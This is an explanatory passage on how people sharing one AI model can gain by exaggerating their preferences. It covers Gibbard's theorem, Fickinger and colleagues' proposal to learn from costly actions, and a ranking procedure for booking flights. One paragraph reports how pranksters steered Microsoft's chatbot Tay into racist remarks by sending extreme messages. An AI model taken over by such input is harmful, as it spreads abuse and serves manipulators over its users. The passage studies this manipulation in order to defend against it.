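A person with her own assistant has no reason to mislead it about her wishes, since it is trying to fulfil them. Once she shares the assistant, she can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ann and Ben each divide 1 point among the three flights according to how much they want each one, and the assistant books the flight with the most points.

If both are honest, the midday flight wins with 0.8 points, and each gets a value of 0.4. If Ann puts her whole point on the early flight, that flight wins, and she gets 0.6 while Ben gets nothing. If Ben then puts his whole point on the late flight, the two flights tie, and a coin toss gives Ann and Ben 0.3 each on average. Each gains by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate, they end up worse off than if both had been honest.

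A different way of counting would not remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which covers any fixed method of turning people's stated preferences into a decision. If more than two outcomes are possible and no one person decides, then in some situations someone can gain by misstating their preferences.

A second paper under the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives the chatbot Tay as an example. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. By sending it extreme messages, the pranksters could shift its behaviour towards what amused them without giving anything up.

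The two papers therefore propose that the system learn from actions that have consequences for the people themselves. In the second paper, person $i$ chooses a course of action $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))\big].$$

The first term is what she gets directly from her own actions. The second is what she expects to get when the system uses $g$ to decide what to do based on her actions and other people's actions $\tau_{-i}$. The number $\beta$ sets how much the direct consequences matter to her. If $\beta$ is large enough, she loses more by misleading the system than she could gain.

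Even moderate direct consequences reduce the number of cases in which a person can gain by voting dishonestly. In one example, three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are settled by chance. When votes have no direct consequences, there is sometimes a gain from voting dishonestly for one third of all possible preferences. This falls to a ninth when $\beta$ is 1, so that the direct consequences matter as much as the outcome of the vote.

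An assistant could apply the idea by looking at flights that Ann and Ben have booked for themselves. Ben is unlikely to take inconvenient flights on ten trips of his own just to influence one joint booking. But if Ann always books the early flight and Ben always books the cheapest, the assistant can't tell from these bookings, even though they are honest, that both would be fairly happy with a midday flight.

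Fickinger and colleagues suggest a way to learn more about people's preferences. The system lets people choose repeatedly, but carries out each person's choice of an option only the first time she picks it. She then has a reason to move on to her second choice, and the order of her picks reveals her ranking. The system scores the options by their places in everyone's rankings and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In some cases it stops early and draws from all the options with equal probability.

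The researchers prove a limit on how far this procedure can fall short of the best total, but the limit gets weaker as the number of options grows. For Ann and Ben, whose values come from an example in the second paper, the procedure would choose the midday flight only about 30% of the time. Both value that flight almost as much as their favourite, but their rankings show only that it is second for each of them.

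The ideas in these papers were tested with proofs and small simulations, not with conversations. In a chat, a person can claim to need the early flight without paying for it or having to take it alone. For an assistant that learns people's wishes only from what they type, $\beta$ is close to zero, so the assistant has little protection against exaggeration.
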